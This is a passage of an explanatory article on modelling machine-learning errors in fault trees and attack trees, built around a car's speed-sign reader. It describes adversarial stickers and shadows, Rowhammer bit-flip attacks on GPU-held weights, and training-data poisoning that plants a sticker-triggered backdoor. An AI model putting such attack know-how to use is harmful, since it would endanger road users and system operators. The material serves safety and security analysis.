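# Machine-learning errors with two possible causes, accident or attack, in fault trees and attack trees

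## What are learned-component errors, fault trees and attack trees?

Fault trees and attack trees are diagrams that risk analysts use to trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes. Safety engineers draw fault trees for accidents, and security analysts draw attack trees for deliberate harm. A neural network that reads road signs is hard to place in either, because it can report the same wrong speed limit whether snow covers half the sign or somebody has put stickers on it.

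### Learned components and the ways they go wrong

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data rather than specified with written rules. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage. In the common form of training, an algorithm receives examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs of road signs labelled with their names. It then adjusts the component to minimise a measure of its mistakes on those examples. In deployment, the component labels new images that come without answers. If the possible labels form a fixed list, such as speed limits, the task is classification, and a wrong label is a misclassification. Training leaves no written rule that an engineer could check against every sign a car will pass, so engineers depend heavily on testing to learn how often the component is wrong.

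The error set of a trained component is all the inputs on which it is wrong. Nobody can list this set for an image classifier because there are too many possible images. In use, the important questions are how often the component receives an input from this set, and why.

A natural error is a wrong output on an input that nobody chose in order to cause it. For example, low evening sun might bleach part of a 30 sign so that a sign reader returns 80. The natural error rate is the probability of a wrong output on an input drawn from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in ordinary use. The same sign reader, with the same error set, can therefore have different natural error rates in Sicily and Lapland.

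Some natural errors come from out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the component was trained on. For a speed-sign reader trained only on painted metal signs, an illuminated speed limit on a motorway gantry is out-of-distribution. The component may well read the illuminated sign correctly, and it may misread a clean metal sign on a clear day, so "out-of-distribution" describes the input and does not imply an error.

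An adversarial input is one that somebody made or selected to cause a wrong output. The standard example comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which describes an algorithm for finding alterations to an object that keep fooling a classifier as the viewpoint and other conditions change. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the target classifier gave the specific wrong label they wanted in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving vehicle.

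Percentages of this sort are attack success rates. An attack success rate is the probability that an attempted attack of a stated kind causes the wrong output, so it depends heavily on the kind of attack and the system attacked. The classifier in the sticker experiment was a research model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) measured published attacks against commercial sign readers. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain products, but they did not carry over to others, and success rates overall were much lower than earlier literature had suggested. The paper identifies one likely reason, a feature common to commercial systems that it calls spatial memorization, and proposes new measures of success that account for this feature at the level of the whole system. A risk analyst needs the rate at which an attack makes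 a car act on the wrong speed limit, which is different from the rate at which it fools a classifier on most video frames.

Attackers can also target the training stage, for instance by tampering with training data. NIST calls such attacks "poisoning" and uses "evasion" for attacks that alter the inputs of a component already in use, such as adversarial stickers. NIST's catalogue excludes failures that need no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, which shows how firmly the security literature separates the two causes of error. Yet NIST warns in the introduction that failures become more likely where a system may meet "novel or adversarial interactions", mentioning unusual and hostile inputs together.

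### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of over 150 papers, reports that a wide range of industries now use the method, including for power plants, aircraft and data centres. The analyst starts with an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down through its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) advises taking very small steps. If no water flows from a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap has failed or that no water reaches it. The underlying cause may be a burst main outside the house, but the analyst should get there one step at a time to avoid skipping a cause on the way.

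Logic gates join each event to the events beneath it. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. Other gates exist, such as a voting gate for "at least two of these three", which an analyst can rewrite with ANDs and ORs. The branches end in basic events, also called leaves, which the analyst does not break down further. The analyst must judge where to stop. NASA advises developing the tree to the level at which the best failure data are available, and going deeper when a decision concerns the smaller parts or when the analyst cannot show that an event is independent of the others.

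An analyst can use a finished tree to find which combinations of basic events are dangerous, even before adding any numbers. A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event means the remaining ones no longer do so. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer that keeps running if either of its two processors fails. Both processors share one power supply. The supply's failure appears under each processor in the diagram, but it is a single event, and while the computer is in use, it is enough to bring the system down. The list of minimal cut sets reveals this weakness, which is easy to miss in the diagram because the processors are redundant.

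To attach numbers, the analyst fixes a period or an occasion and gives each basic event a probability of occurring within it. The usual further assumption is that the basic events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. If no basic event feeds more than one gate, the probabilities then pass upwards by two rules. For inputs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ,

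- the output of an AND gate has probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ;
- the output of an OR gate has probability 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The probability of an OR gate is 1 minus the probability that none of its inputs occurs. In an example from the survey, an AND gate has three inputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so its probability is their product, 0.012. An OR gate combines this result with another basic event of probability 0.1, giving the top event a probability of 1 − 0.988 × 0.9 = 0.1108.

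When the probabilities are small, analysts often add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which is called the rare-event approximation. The sum is too high, and the error is large when failures are common. For ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, the sum is 1, but the probability that at least one occurs is 0.65.

Independence assumptions deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because a wrong one can make a system look far safer than it is. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The gate's true probability is 0.1, but multiplying the two input probabilities gives 0.01. In a milder case, a component and its spare come from the same manufacturer and share a defect. The analyst can fix this by adding the shared cause as its own basic event and connecting it to both components, but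 has to think of the cause first, because no algorithm can find it in a tree that omits it.

### Attack trees

Attack trees use the same kind of diagram to show how an attacker could reach a goal. Forerunners existed from 1991, and *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explained the method to a wide audience of programmers. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe, and the attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have arranged beforehand for a faulty installation. An OR gate joins these alternatives. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which requires the attacker to listen in on the owner and to get the owner to say the combination aloud. An AND gate joins these two steps because both are necessary.

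The leaves in Schneier's attack trees can hold many kinds of value besides probability. If they hold costs, an OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest input and an AND gate adds up the costs of its inputs, so the root gives the cost of the cheapest successful attack. Which branches matter depends on the attacker. Organised criminals can afford expensive methods and will risk prison, while a bored graduate student usually will not resort to bribery or blackmail.

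In their basic, "static" form, where the order of events doesn't matter, fault trees and attack trees are mathematically the same object. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga show this in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (2021) with the example of a wooden gate in a fence. In the fault tree, the gate breaks if its planks rot or its hinges rust, and rusting requires iron hinges, humid air and enough time. In the attack tree, an intruder gets through by cracking the planks or dislodging the hinges, and dislodging the hinges requires a fragile alloy, a crowbar and enough strength. Both trees have the form "a, or else b and c and d", so both have the minimal cut sets {a} and {b, c, d}. Minimal cut sets determine exactly which combinations of events bring about the top event, so the two trees are logically identical. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) uses the same equivalence. It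 defines fault trees over a given set of basic events as the attack trees over that set, then derives the probability of system failure from an attack tree "thought of as a fault tree".

A leaf of a fault tree stands for something that breaks or goes wrong by itself, while a leaf of an attack tree stands for a step that somebody takes. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, describing safety as the absence of unintended failures and security as the absence of malicious attacks. Some formalisms combine the two, such as the attack-fault tree, in which every leaf is either a basic component failure or a basic attack step (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019, *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees*).

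The difference in meaning also affects the calculations. Engineers can often estimate how long a pump or a relay will last, but as Budde and colleagues point out, it is much harder to estimate the probability that someone will try a given attack and succeed. Partly for that reason, security analysts often score an OR gate by its most promising attack alone instead of by the total probability.

### A sign reader in a car

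As an example, with invented figures throughout, a car adjusts its speed to the limits it reads from road signs. The top event is that the car exceeds the speed limit after passing a sign, and the analyst assesses it per sign. It occurs if the sign reader, a learned component, reports too high a limit AND a check against a stored map fails to correct the reading.

| Invented quantity | Value |
|---|---|
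| Natural error rate of the sign reader | 1 in 1,000 signs |
| Signs on which somebody attempts an attack | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Attack success rate | 1 in 2 attempts |
| Map check fails to correct a misreading | 1 in 100 |

Take natural causes alone. The tree then has two basic events under one AND gate, and its only minimal cut set contains them both. If they are independent, the top event has probability

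0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000 signs. A car that passes twenty signs a day would speed for this reason about once in fourteen years, and a fleet of five thousand such cars about once a day. The product would be too low if the two events tended to occur together. Roadworks might do it, with a temporary sign that the reader has never seen and the map does not yet contain. The example assumes that they do not.

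An analyst who adds an attacker to the tree can represent the misreading with one leaf or two. The first option treats "the reader reports too high a limit" as a single basic event, whatever caused it. The second replaces that leaf with an OR gate over two leaves, one for natural misreadings and one for attacks. NASA's handbook offers some support for the second option, since it describes the inputs of an OR gate as restatements of the output that are more specific about its cause. For example, a valve may be closed because the hardware failed, because of human error, or because someone was testing it. But the handbook also distinguishes a failure mode, which is what goes wrong with a component, from the mechanisms that produce it, and notes that mechanisms will often lie below the level of detail at which a system designer's tree stops. Here the misreading is the mode, and snow and stickers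 are mechanisms, so a single leaf may be enough.

The other difficulty is the evidence for the numbers. An engineer who drives test cars past a million signs and counts a thousand misreadings has a good estimate of the natural error rate on those roads. At the invented frequency of attacks, those million signs would include about one attempted attack. What, if anything, can the engineer infer from the 1 in 1,000 error rate about how well the reader would perform against someone trying to fool it?

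## How can an accident and an attack cause the same error?

A model that reads road signs makes the same error on a given image whether low sun or an attacker's stickers produced it. If an engineer tests the model on a million signs along ordinary roads, the measured error rate depends on both which images the model misreads and how often those roads produce them. Putting stickers on signs changes how often those images occur without changing the model.

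### One error set, two ways in

A trained classifier is usually deterministic, so the same image gets the same label every time. Exceptions occur, for example when a chip adds numbers in a varying order, but they rarely change the label. A relay, by contrast, may work one day and stick the next under seemingly identical conditions. When an analyst assigns an error probability to a sign reader, the randomness is therefore almost entirely in which images it receives.

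Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write E for the error set of a classifier. The natural error rate is the probability that the operational profile assigns to E. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, write it as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

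Here x runs over all possible inputs. I(x) is 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the probability density of x being the next input. An image adds to λ only if it is in E and occurs on the road. A component can therefore have a large error set and a tiny natural error rate.

Dong and colleagues use misclassifications as basic events in fault trees, and λ is the number required for each such event. Their definition assumes that successive inputs are independent. Thirty video frames of one snow-covered sign are not independent, which is a good reason to count errors per sign, as in the car example. Dong and colleagues also count only the errors that matter for safety. Misreading an 80 sign as 30 does not make the car speed, so the analyst needs only the part of E in which the reported limit is too high.

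An attacker does not wait for the roads to deliver an image from E. Suppose that x is the image that would otherwise have reached the camera. Let A(x) be the set of all images that the attacker could put in its place, given their tools, their knowledge and their need for secrecy. The attack can succeed only if A(x) and E have at least one image in common. Over all the occasions on which somebody attacks,

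attack success rate ≤ P(A(x) ∩ E ≠ ∅).

Real attackers usually fall short of this limit. They have to find the shared image, often without seeing inside the component, and then make it work despite rain and changing viewpoints. Ford and colleagues study a simple special case in which A(x) holds every image within a distance ε of x. They define "adversarial robustness" as the probability that an image drawn from the natural distribution has no error within ε of it.

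In the invented example of the car, the natural error rate is 1 in 1,000 and the attack success rate is 1 in 2. A single error set can produce both rates. Suppose the sign reader fails only when a slanting shadow crosses the sign. The sun casts that shadow on one sign in a thousand. An attacker with a sheet of cardboard can cast it on any sign, and gets the angle right for half the passing cars.

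*Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) describes a similar outdoor test, in which a piece of cardboard cast a shadow on a US speed limit 25 sign. As a camera moved towards the sign, the classifier was wrong on every video frame and reported a limit of 35 on 95.91% of them. The researchers marked the sign's position in each frame by hand, so the result applies only to the classifier. A car would also have to find the sign in the scene.

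A(x) depends on the attacker's limits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe attackers by what they know about the component, whether they need one specific wrong label, and what they can do to the input. This last limit ranges from making only changes that no human could detect to presenting any input at all. Many earlier papers on defences had assumed very small changes, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker would need a change to be undetectable. The stickers on the stop sign in the 2017 experiment were plainly visible. They produced the label "Speed Limit 45", according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

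Whether an accident or an attack causes an error also depends on the system around the component. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports on thirty combinations of vehicle, sign type and attack. The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they prepared the attacks on publicly available models. Two combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Spatial memorization may explain part of the gap. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed. An attack that hides a sign must therefore prevent recognition at every moment when it could happen, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. The same should hold for accidents, so a moment of glare will rarely hide a sign from such a system, though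 it might create a false one.

Both causes lead into E, but possibly into different parts of it, and the evidence on this is mixed. Ford and colleagues took a photograph that a classifier got right, found one error by adding random noise and another by a deliberate search, and drew the flat slice of image space through all three images. For a classifier of small photographs, 0.21% of the noisy versions were classified as "frog", and the two errors lay in the same connected region of E. The deliberate error was much closer to the original, at a distance of 0.159, compared with 2.22 for a typical noisy version. A slice for a larger model showed the same pattern. However, these are only two slices through spaces with thousands of dimensions, and random noise only roughly approximates the conditions a camera encounters on the road.

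In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a controlled visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. When they approximated unlimited training data, ordinary test errors tended to lie close to that boundary, on images that are also harder for people. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, often on images that no person would get wrong. But when the researchers restricted the attacker to the kind of image that the task itself produces, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining ones resembled ordinary test errors. This suggests that an accident and an attack are more likely to cause the same errors when the attacker uses things that occur anyway, such as shadows, than when the attacker computes a pattern that would never occur naturally.

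### The weakness and its trigger

*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) takes its vocabulary from the ISO 27000 standards for information security, in which a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit but that does no damage in itself. For the sign reader, the weakness is that E contains images that could turn up on a road. The trigger is whatever puts one of those images in front of the camera, such as a snowfall or a sticker. An accident and an attack can share a weakness and differ only in the trigger. An analyst could give the weakness its own node in the tree.

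The distinction affects which remedy engineers choose. If they retrain the reader on shadowed signs and E shrinks, the sun and the cardboard both lose their effect. If road workers cut back the trees that shade the signs, they remove only the natural trigger. Retraining is unlikely to eliminate every error, however. Kawamoto and colleagues note that no known algorithm produces a component that is right on every adversarial input, so they also look for protection elsewhere in the system. The car's map check is an example.

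Some triggers made by attackers are copies of natural ones. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) examines how a classifier reads images of street signs that appear to have fallen leaves on them, and reports misreadings made with 97% confidence. A leaf on a real sign may have fallen from a tree, or someone may have stuck it there.

An attacker may not need to create or alter an input. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop-sign detectors are imperfect, so they must already fail on some ordinary, unaltered signs, and in the worst case an attacker can choose any naturally occurring sign to start from. Suppose someone learns that a car misreads one faded 30 sign on a country road. They can make the car speed by sending it down that road. The image of the sign belongs to the operational profile, and an engineer on a test drive would have recorded it as a natural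 error. When someone selects it to cause the error, it becomes an adversarial input, even though the two images can be identical in every pixel. Gilmer and colleagues accept this consequence because they call an input adversarial when an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like.

Other interference does not involve the error set. For example, wind or people sometimes knock over stop signs. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a sign is far easier than computing a subtle pattern for it, and that it works every time. But a fallen sign gives the sign reader no legible image to misread. The weakness is that the car depends on the sign being upright, so the analyst needs a separate event for missing signs, which can also have a natural or a deliberate cause.

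### Bit flips in the stored weights

A sign reader's behaviour also depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and the computer then stores in memory. If a weight changes, the error set changes too, and the reader may misread signs it used to read correctly. Here the trigger acts on the component and leaves its inputs unchanged.

Computers store numbers as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Radiation can flip a bit without permanently damaging the chip, an event engineers call a soft error. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) describes a small network that detects misclassifications caused by soft errors in the weights of the network it supervises. It detected single errors with over 90% accuracy in validation on five combinations of network and image set. Earlier studies of brain-inspired chips found that the effects of radiation ranged from a minor loss of accuracy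 to complete failure, according to *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), which describes a method for testing a neural network on a chip in a neutron beam.

Attackers can also flip bits. If a program reads one part of a memory chip rapidly enough, bits in neighbouring parts may flip, an effect known as Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced this effect on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. A single flipped bit cut the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71.26% to 0.08%. For one of them, the error rate on ordinary test images rose from about 20% to 99.9%. Other single flips lowered average accuracy by no more than 0.02 percentage points.

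The position of the bit explains the difference. The classifiers stored each weight in sixteen bits. Some of these hold the number's digits, and some hold an exponent that sets its size, like the power of ten in scientific notation. If the most significant bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. If the least significant bit of the digits flips, the same weight changes by less than one part in a thousand.

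If stray particles struck all the bits of a weight equally often, about one hit in sixteen would land on the dangerous bit. Lin and colleagues made fifty attempts on each classifier, flipping a bit in a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. When they flipped the dangerous bit, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the original accuracy on average. An engineer who averaged the harm from random flips could estimate the harm from radiation well but badly underestimate this attack, because the attacker can keep trying and needs only one very harmful flip.

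The attack worked under fairly narrow conditions. The attacker had to be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. Error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a flipped one, also had to be off, which is the default on that type of GPU. None of the flips landed on the most damaging position when weights were stored in 32 bits, and two other GPU models showed no flips. Outsiders can rarely run programs on a car's processor, so the result is more relevant to components that run in data centres.

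Error correction stopped the attack in 2025, but it does not stop its successor, GPUThor. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), an advisory for research-computing sites, explains that GPUThor flips several bits at once, more than the correction can handle. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), the researchers confirmed the attack on four Nvidia workstation cards. They recorded 387 double errors, which the hardware detected but could not repair, and two triple errors, which it silently changed to a wrong value. In a classifier's memory, a triple error like these would leave a wrong weight and no warning. However, the researchers recorded only two such errors, and the attacks they demonstrated in full aimed to crash the GPU and take over the host computer. The Next Web also reports that neither Nvidia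 nor the researchers found flips on several other types of GPU memory.

Accidental causes such as ageing parts and manufacturing defects can also produce silent data corruption, which *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes as getting past error correction. In a simulation campaign of over three million simulator hours, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns caused by faults in a GPU's circuits, and that such faults could also turn a result into zero, infinity or "not a number". A test that injects one random bit flip at a time can therefore miss many accidental errors, as well as most of those an attacker would choose.

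### Faults in the training data

An accident or an attack can also introduce the same error earlier, while engineers are still preparing the component. People who label thousands of sign photographs will sometimes enter the wrong speed limit. A poisoner enters wrong labels on purpose or adds mislabeled photographs. In both cases, the training algorithm fits the component to false examples, and the resulting error set may include signs that a well-trained component would have read correctly.

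The pattern of the false labels can matter more than their number. Suppose that 300 out of 30,000 photographs of speed-limit-30 signs are labeled 80. If tired annotators mislabeled them at random, every kind of 30 sign still has about 99 correct labels for each wrong one, and the sign reader will probably learn to ignore the mistakes. If instead the 300 photographs are the only ones that show a small yellow sticker, the sign reader may learn that a yellow sticker means 80. It would then pass its ordinary tests but fail on any sign with that sticker.

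A poisoner would aim for the second pattern, which security researchers call a backdoor, but an accident could also produce it. For example, the 300 photographs might all come from a town that puts yellow inspection stickers on its signs, and someone might have attached the wrong label file to that batch. An engineer who found the false labels would see the same data in both cases.

Kawamoto and colleagues note that a backdoor attack requires malicious action twice, once during development and again in operation. The question "accident or attack?" therefore arises separately for the weakness and for the trigger:

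| | Natural trigger | Contrived trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental weakness** | Low sun casts a shadow that the reader cannot handle | Someone casts the same shadow with cardboard |
| **Planted weakness** | A town's inspection sticker happens to match the poisoner's | The poisoner puts the sticker on a sign |

An attacker can plant a weakness in a car's sign reader by tampering with its training data, and an ordinary sign may later trigger that weakness by chance. The misreading counts as a natural error because nobody chose the sign to fool the car, but it would not have happened without the attack on the training data. An analyst who gives the sign reader one leaf for natural errors and another for adversarial inputs has to decide where to put this case.

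Training can go wrong even with flawless data. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) examines permanent GPU faults, caused by manufacturing defects or wear, that disturb the weights of large language models during training without causing a visible failure. Small deviations can compound over billions of updates. In experiments that injected faults on a single GPU, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* found that repeating the latest training step effectively limits the damage once the fault is detected. This remedy takes fairly little computation, but it would not remove the effect of a poisoned example, because the repeated step would use the same data.

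### How standards and law divide the causes

Official texts mostly cover accidents and attacks in separate documents or clauses. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It attributes them to a functional insufficiency, such as a sign reader that performs poorly in glare, combined with a triggering condition, such as low sun behind a sign. These correspond closely to weakness and trigger. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and leaves faults in a car's electronics to an older standard, ISO 26262.

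ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers the cybersecurity of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It also starts from a weakness, which counts as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it through a series of deliberate actions. A manufacturer that follows both standards may therefore record the same defect twice, as a functional insufficiency in one analysis and as a vulnerability in the other. Stickers are an awkward fit for the cybersecurity standard because whoever applies them never touches the car's electronics.

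Two newer documents cover AI specifically. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is about the safety of AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it can cover a misreading in snow, a batch of wrong labels and a bit flipped by radiation, but it does not name attackers as a cause. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which is about AI and functional safety in any industry, comes closer to treating accidents and attacks together, because it discusses changes in the environment, malicious inputs and hardware problems together as risk factors. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

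Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats the two causes separately. Article 15(4) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Article 15(5) requires them to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The list ends with "model flaws", which an accident could expose just as well as an attack.

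Neither paragraph applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes certain rules under vehicle law.

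Some everyday cases are hard to classify as accidents or attacks. A vandal who sprays paint on a 30 sign to annoy the council acts deliberately but is not trying to fool systems that read signs. Any resulting misreading is therefore a natural error, and Article 15(4) is the closer fit. Gilmer and colleagues found many vendors of T-shirts printed with speed limit signs. Someone might wear one because they like the design or because they hope to confuse passing cars.

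The faded sign on the country road is even harder to classify as an accident or an attack. Whoever sends the car past it is trying to exploit a vulnerability, as Article 15(5) describes, but nobody designed the input. An engineer working to ISO 21448 would treat the faded paint as an ordinary triggering condition and would probably have already recorded it during a test drive.

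## How do existing tree methods represent an event with both causes?

A safety engineer would put the faded sign in a fault tree, and a security analyst would put the person who exploits it in an attack tree, so the misreading would appear in two unconnected diagrams. Kolb and colleagues searched publications up to 2020 for model-based methods that analyse safety and security together and found fourteen, half of which combine fault trees with attack trees. Four of these combinations draw an event with both causes in much the same way, as an OR gate with an accident on one side and an attack on the other. They differ in what an analyst can put on each side and whether both sides can have the same kind of number.

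### Attack trees under the leaves of a fault tree

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of tree is to take a fault-tree leaf that an attacker could cause and make it the goal of an attack tree, leaving the rest of the fault tree unchanged. Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian proposed this for the control systems of critical infrastructure in *Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees* (2009). In the car example, the leaf is "the reader reports too high a limit". An AND gate beneath it might join the steps of finding a suitable sign, making stickers that fool the reader, and putting them up unnoticed. If every leaf has a probability, the ordinary rules for AND and OR gates give the probability of the top event.

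Steiner (2016), in *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems*, criticises several methods of this kind, including the 2009 one, for defining how to calculate with attack probabilities without discussing the fact that analysts usually don't have them.

Another limitation is that an attack tree can feed into a fault tree but not the reverse. Kolb and colleagues find no clear way in this method to make an attack step depend on an event in the fault tree. For example, an attacker might wait until snow covers half a sign, then add a small sticker that would have had no effect on a clean one. This attack needs an accident as one of its steps, so a pure attack tree under the leaf cannot represent it.

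Kolb and colleagues also question the assumption that attackers want the failure at the top of the fault tree. For example, an intruder may set off a fire alarm only because the alarm releases a door lock. The failure is then a step towards a burglary, which the fault tree does not include.

Failure-attack-countermeasure graphs, which date from 2015, make the OR gate explicit and add protective measures to the diagram. According to Kolb and colleagues, the analyst first imports the finished fault trees and adds safety countermeasures. The analyst then joins each attack tree to a failure with an OR gate, to show that the failure can happen by itself or be caused by an attacker, and finally adds security countermeasures.

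In such a graph, the position of a countermeasure shows which cause it acts on. Trimming trees that shade road signs would go on the accident side of the car's OR gate, and removing stickers would go on the attack side. The map check goes above the gate because it can correct a misreading from either cause. Kolb and colleagues say that the original publication did not analyse its graphs. The calculations for plain combinations of fault trees and attack trees should work on them too.

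### Steiner's attacker component

Steiner's doctoral thesis builds on component fault trees, which divide a large fault tree into smaller trees, one for each part of the system, connected through input and output ports. In the car, the sign reader and the map check would each have their own tree, and an engineer could reuse the reader's tree for another model of car.

The thesis distinguishes two kinds of basic event. A safety event is caused by a random fault in the system. A security event is triggered from outside the system by a malicious attacker "(or a random fault)". The words in brackets would allow a single leaf for a misreading with both causes, which would count as a security event.

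However, such a leaf fits poorly with the rest of Steiner's method, and in practice he separates the two causes. He gives probabilities only to safety events, so the leaf could not carry the natural error rate. He also says that a combination made up entirely of security events depends only on external influences, which would be wrong if a random fault could also cause them.

Safety experts first build an ordinary component fault tree. Security experts then go through it from the top event down, looking for events that an attacker could also cause. They pay particular attention to where components exchange data or sense their surroundings. Steiner's example is a robot that avoids obstacles with infrared range finders. Someone who shines an infrared laser pointer at a range finder might make the robot miss a real obstacle or react to one that isn't there.

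Wherever the security experts find such an event, they insert an OR gate that joins the original branch to an input port representing the vulnerability. The port leads to a separate attacker component, which contains the attack as either a single leaf or a full attack tree. For a new attack, the analyst adds it to the attacker component and, if necessary, adds a port to the system's tree.

For the sign reader, this gives an OR gate with a leaf for natural misreadings and a port for adversarial inputs. The port roughly corresponds to a weakness and the attacker component to its trigger, but only for attacks. Misreadings caused by low sun belong to the natural leaf, even if the sun triggers the same weakness as an attacker's cardboard. An analyst who removed the port after retraining the reader on shadowed signs would also have to remember to lower the number on the natural leaf.

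Steiner considered building a complete fault tree and a complete attack tree separately, then joining them at the events they share. Two full analyses might miss fewer causes, and an organisation could reuse trees it already has. But merging the trees automatically is unreliable, because events with the same name can have different meanings. For example, a safety engineer may use "sign misread" only for speed limits read as too high, while a security analyst may use it for any wrong label.

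Considering attacks can change which events need a countermeasure, even when an attack has the same effect as an accident. For example, jamming a radio link has the same effect as a random communication fault, so an ordinary safety analysis should already include the loss of the link. But Steiner argues that analysts may have judged the random fault too rare to need a countermeasure, and that taking deliberate jamming into account can reverse that decision.

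### An off-road robot with 126 ways to fail

The first system Steiner analysed was RAVON, a 750 kg off-road robot at the University of Kaiserslautern. If its sensors miss an obstacle, a safety circuit should stop the robot when a bumper touches something. The top event is that the robot does not stop in front of the obstacle.

One branch of the tree concerns the controllers of the wheel motors. They can fail to brake the robot in three ways, and each has an accidental and a deliberate cause:

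| What goes wrong | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brake settings | Wrong settings, 10⁻⁵ | Someone changes the settings, low |
| Control software | Software fault, 10⁻⁷ | Someone manipulates the software, low |
| Stop signal | Short circuit at the input, 10⁻⁵ | Someone bypasses the input, low |

Any one of these six events is enough to cause the top event. Most of the probabilities are Steiner's order-of-magnitude estimates. The attack ratings depend on how much access each attack requires, so tampering with the robot is rated "low" and jamming a radio signal from a distance is rated "high".

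The other branch occurs only if an emergency button, a wireless emergency button and the bumper circuit all fail. Their failures have four, six and five possible causes respectively, which gives 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 combinations. The six single events bring the tree's total to 126 minimal cut sets.

Of the 126 cut sets in Steiner's tree, 21 consist entirely of accidents, 15 consist entirely of attacks, and 90 combine the two. A conventional fault tree with the same accidental leaves would contain only the 21 accidental sets. In one of the mixed sets, the emergency button is out of reach, somebody jams the wireless button, and the bumper relay is broken.

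In this early analysis, Steiner drew the attacks as ordinary leaves inside the robot's tree. The separate attacker component appears only in his later examples, a farming system and an infusion pump.

### A probability and a likelihood in one rating

Steiner has two main reasons for not giving attacks probabilities. First, data on successful attacks are scarce because companies rarely publish them, and whether anyone tries an attack depends on motives, money and access. Second, the steps of an attack are far from independent. Someone who has found a way into a network will probably try the next step, whereas a broken relay doesn't make a flat battery more likely.

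He therefore rates attacks on a short scale, such as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high, and calls the rating a likelihood. Steiner and Liggesmeyer likewise argue that such scales make more sense for security events than numbers between 0 and 1. A cut set then gets a probability from its safety events and a likelihood from its security events. If it has no events of one kind, the corresponding value stays undefined.

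Steiner works through an example in which the top event is that a controller's output value is too high. The tree has four minimal cut sets:

| Cut set | Kind | Probability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller behaves wrongly | Safety | 10⁻⁹ | Undefined |
| An attacker finds a network socket (2), fakes a device address (3) and gets credentials (1) | Security | Undefined | 1 |
| An attacker finds a wireless network (3), breaks its key (1) and gets credentials (1) | Security | Undefined | 1 |
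| An attacker raises the sensor value (1) and the controller has no error handling | Mixed | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |

Within a cut set, the probabilities multiply as usual. The likelihood is that of the least likely step, because the attack needs every step. The network attacks therefore have a likelihood of 1, although some of their steps are rated 2 or 3.

For the probability of the top event, Steiner combines the two cut sets that have one:

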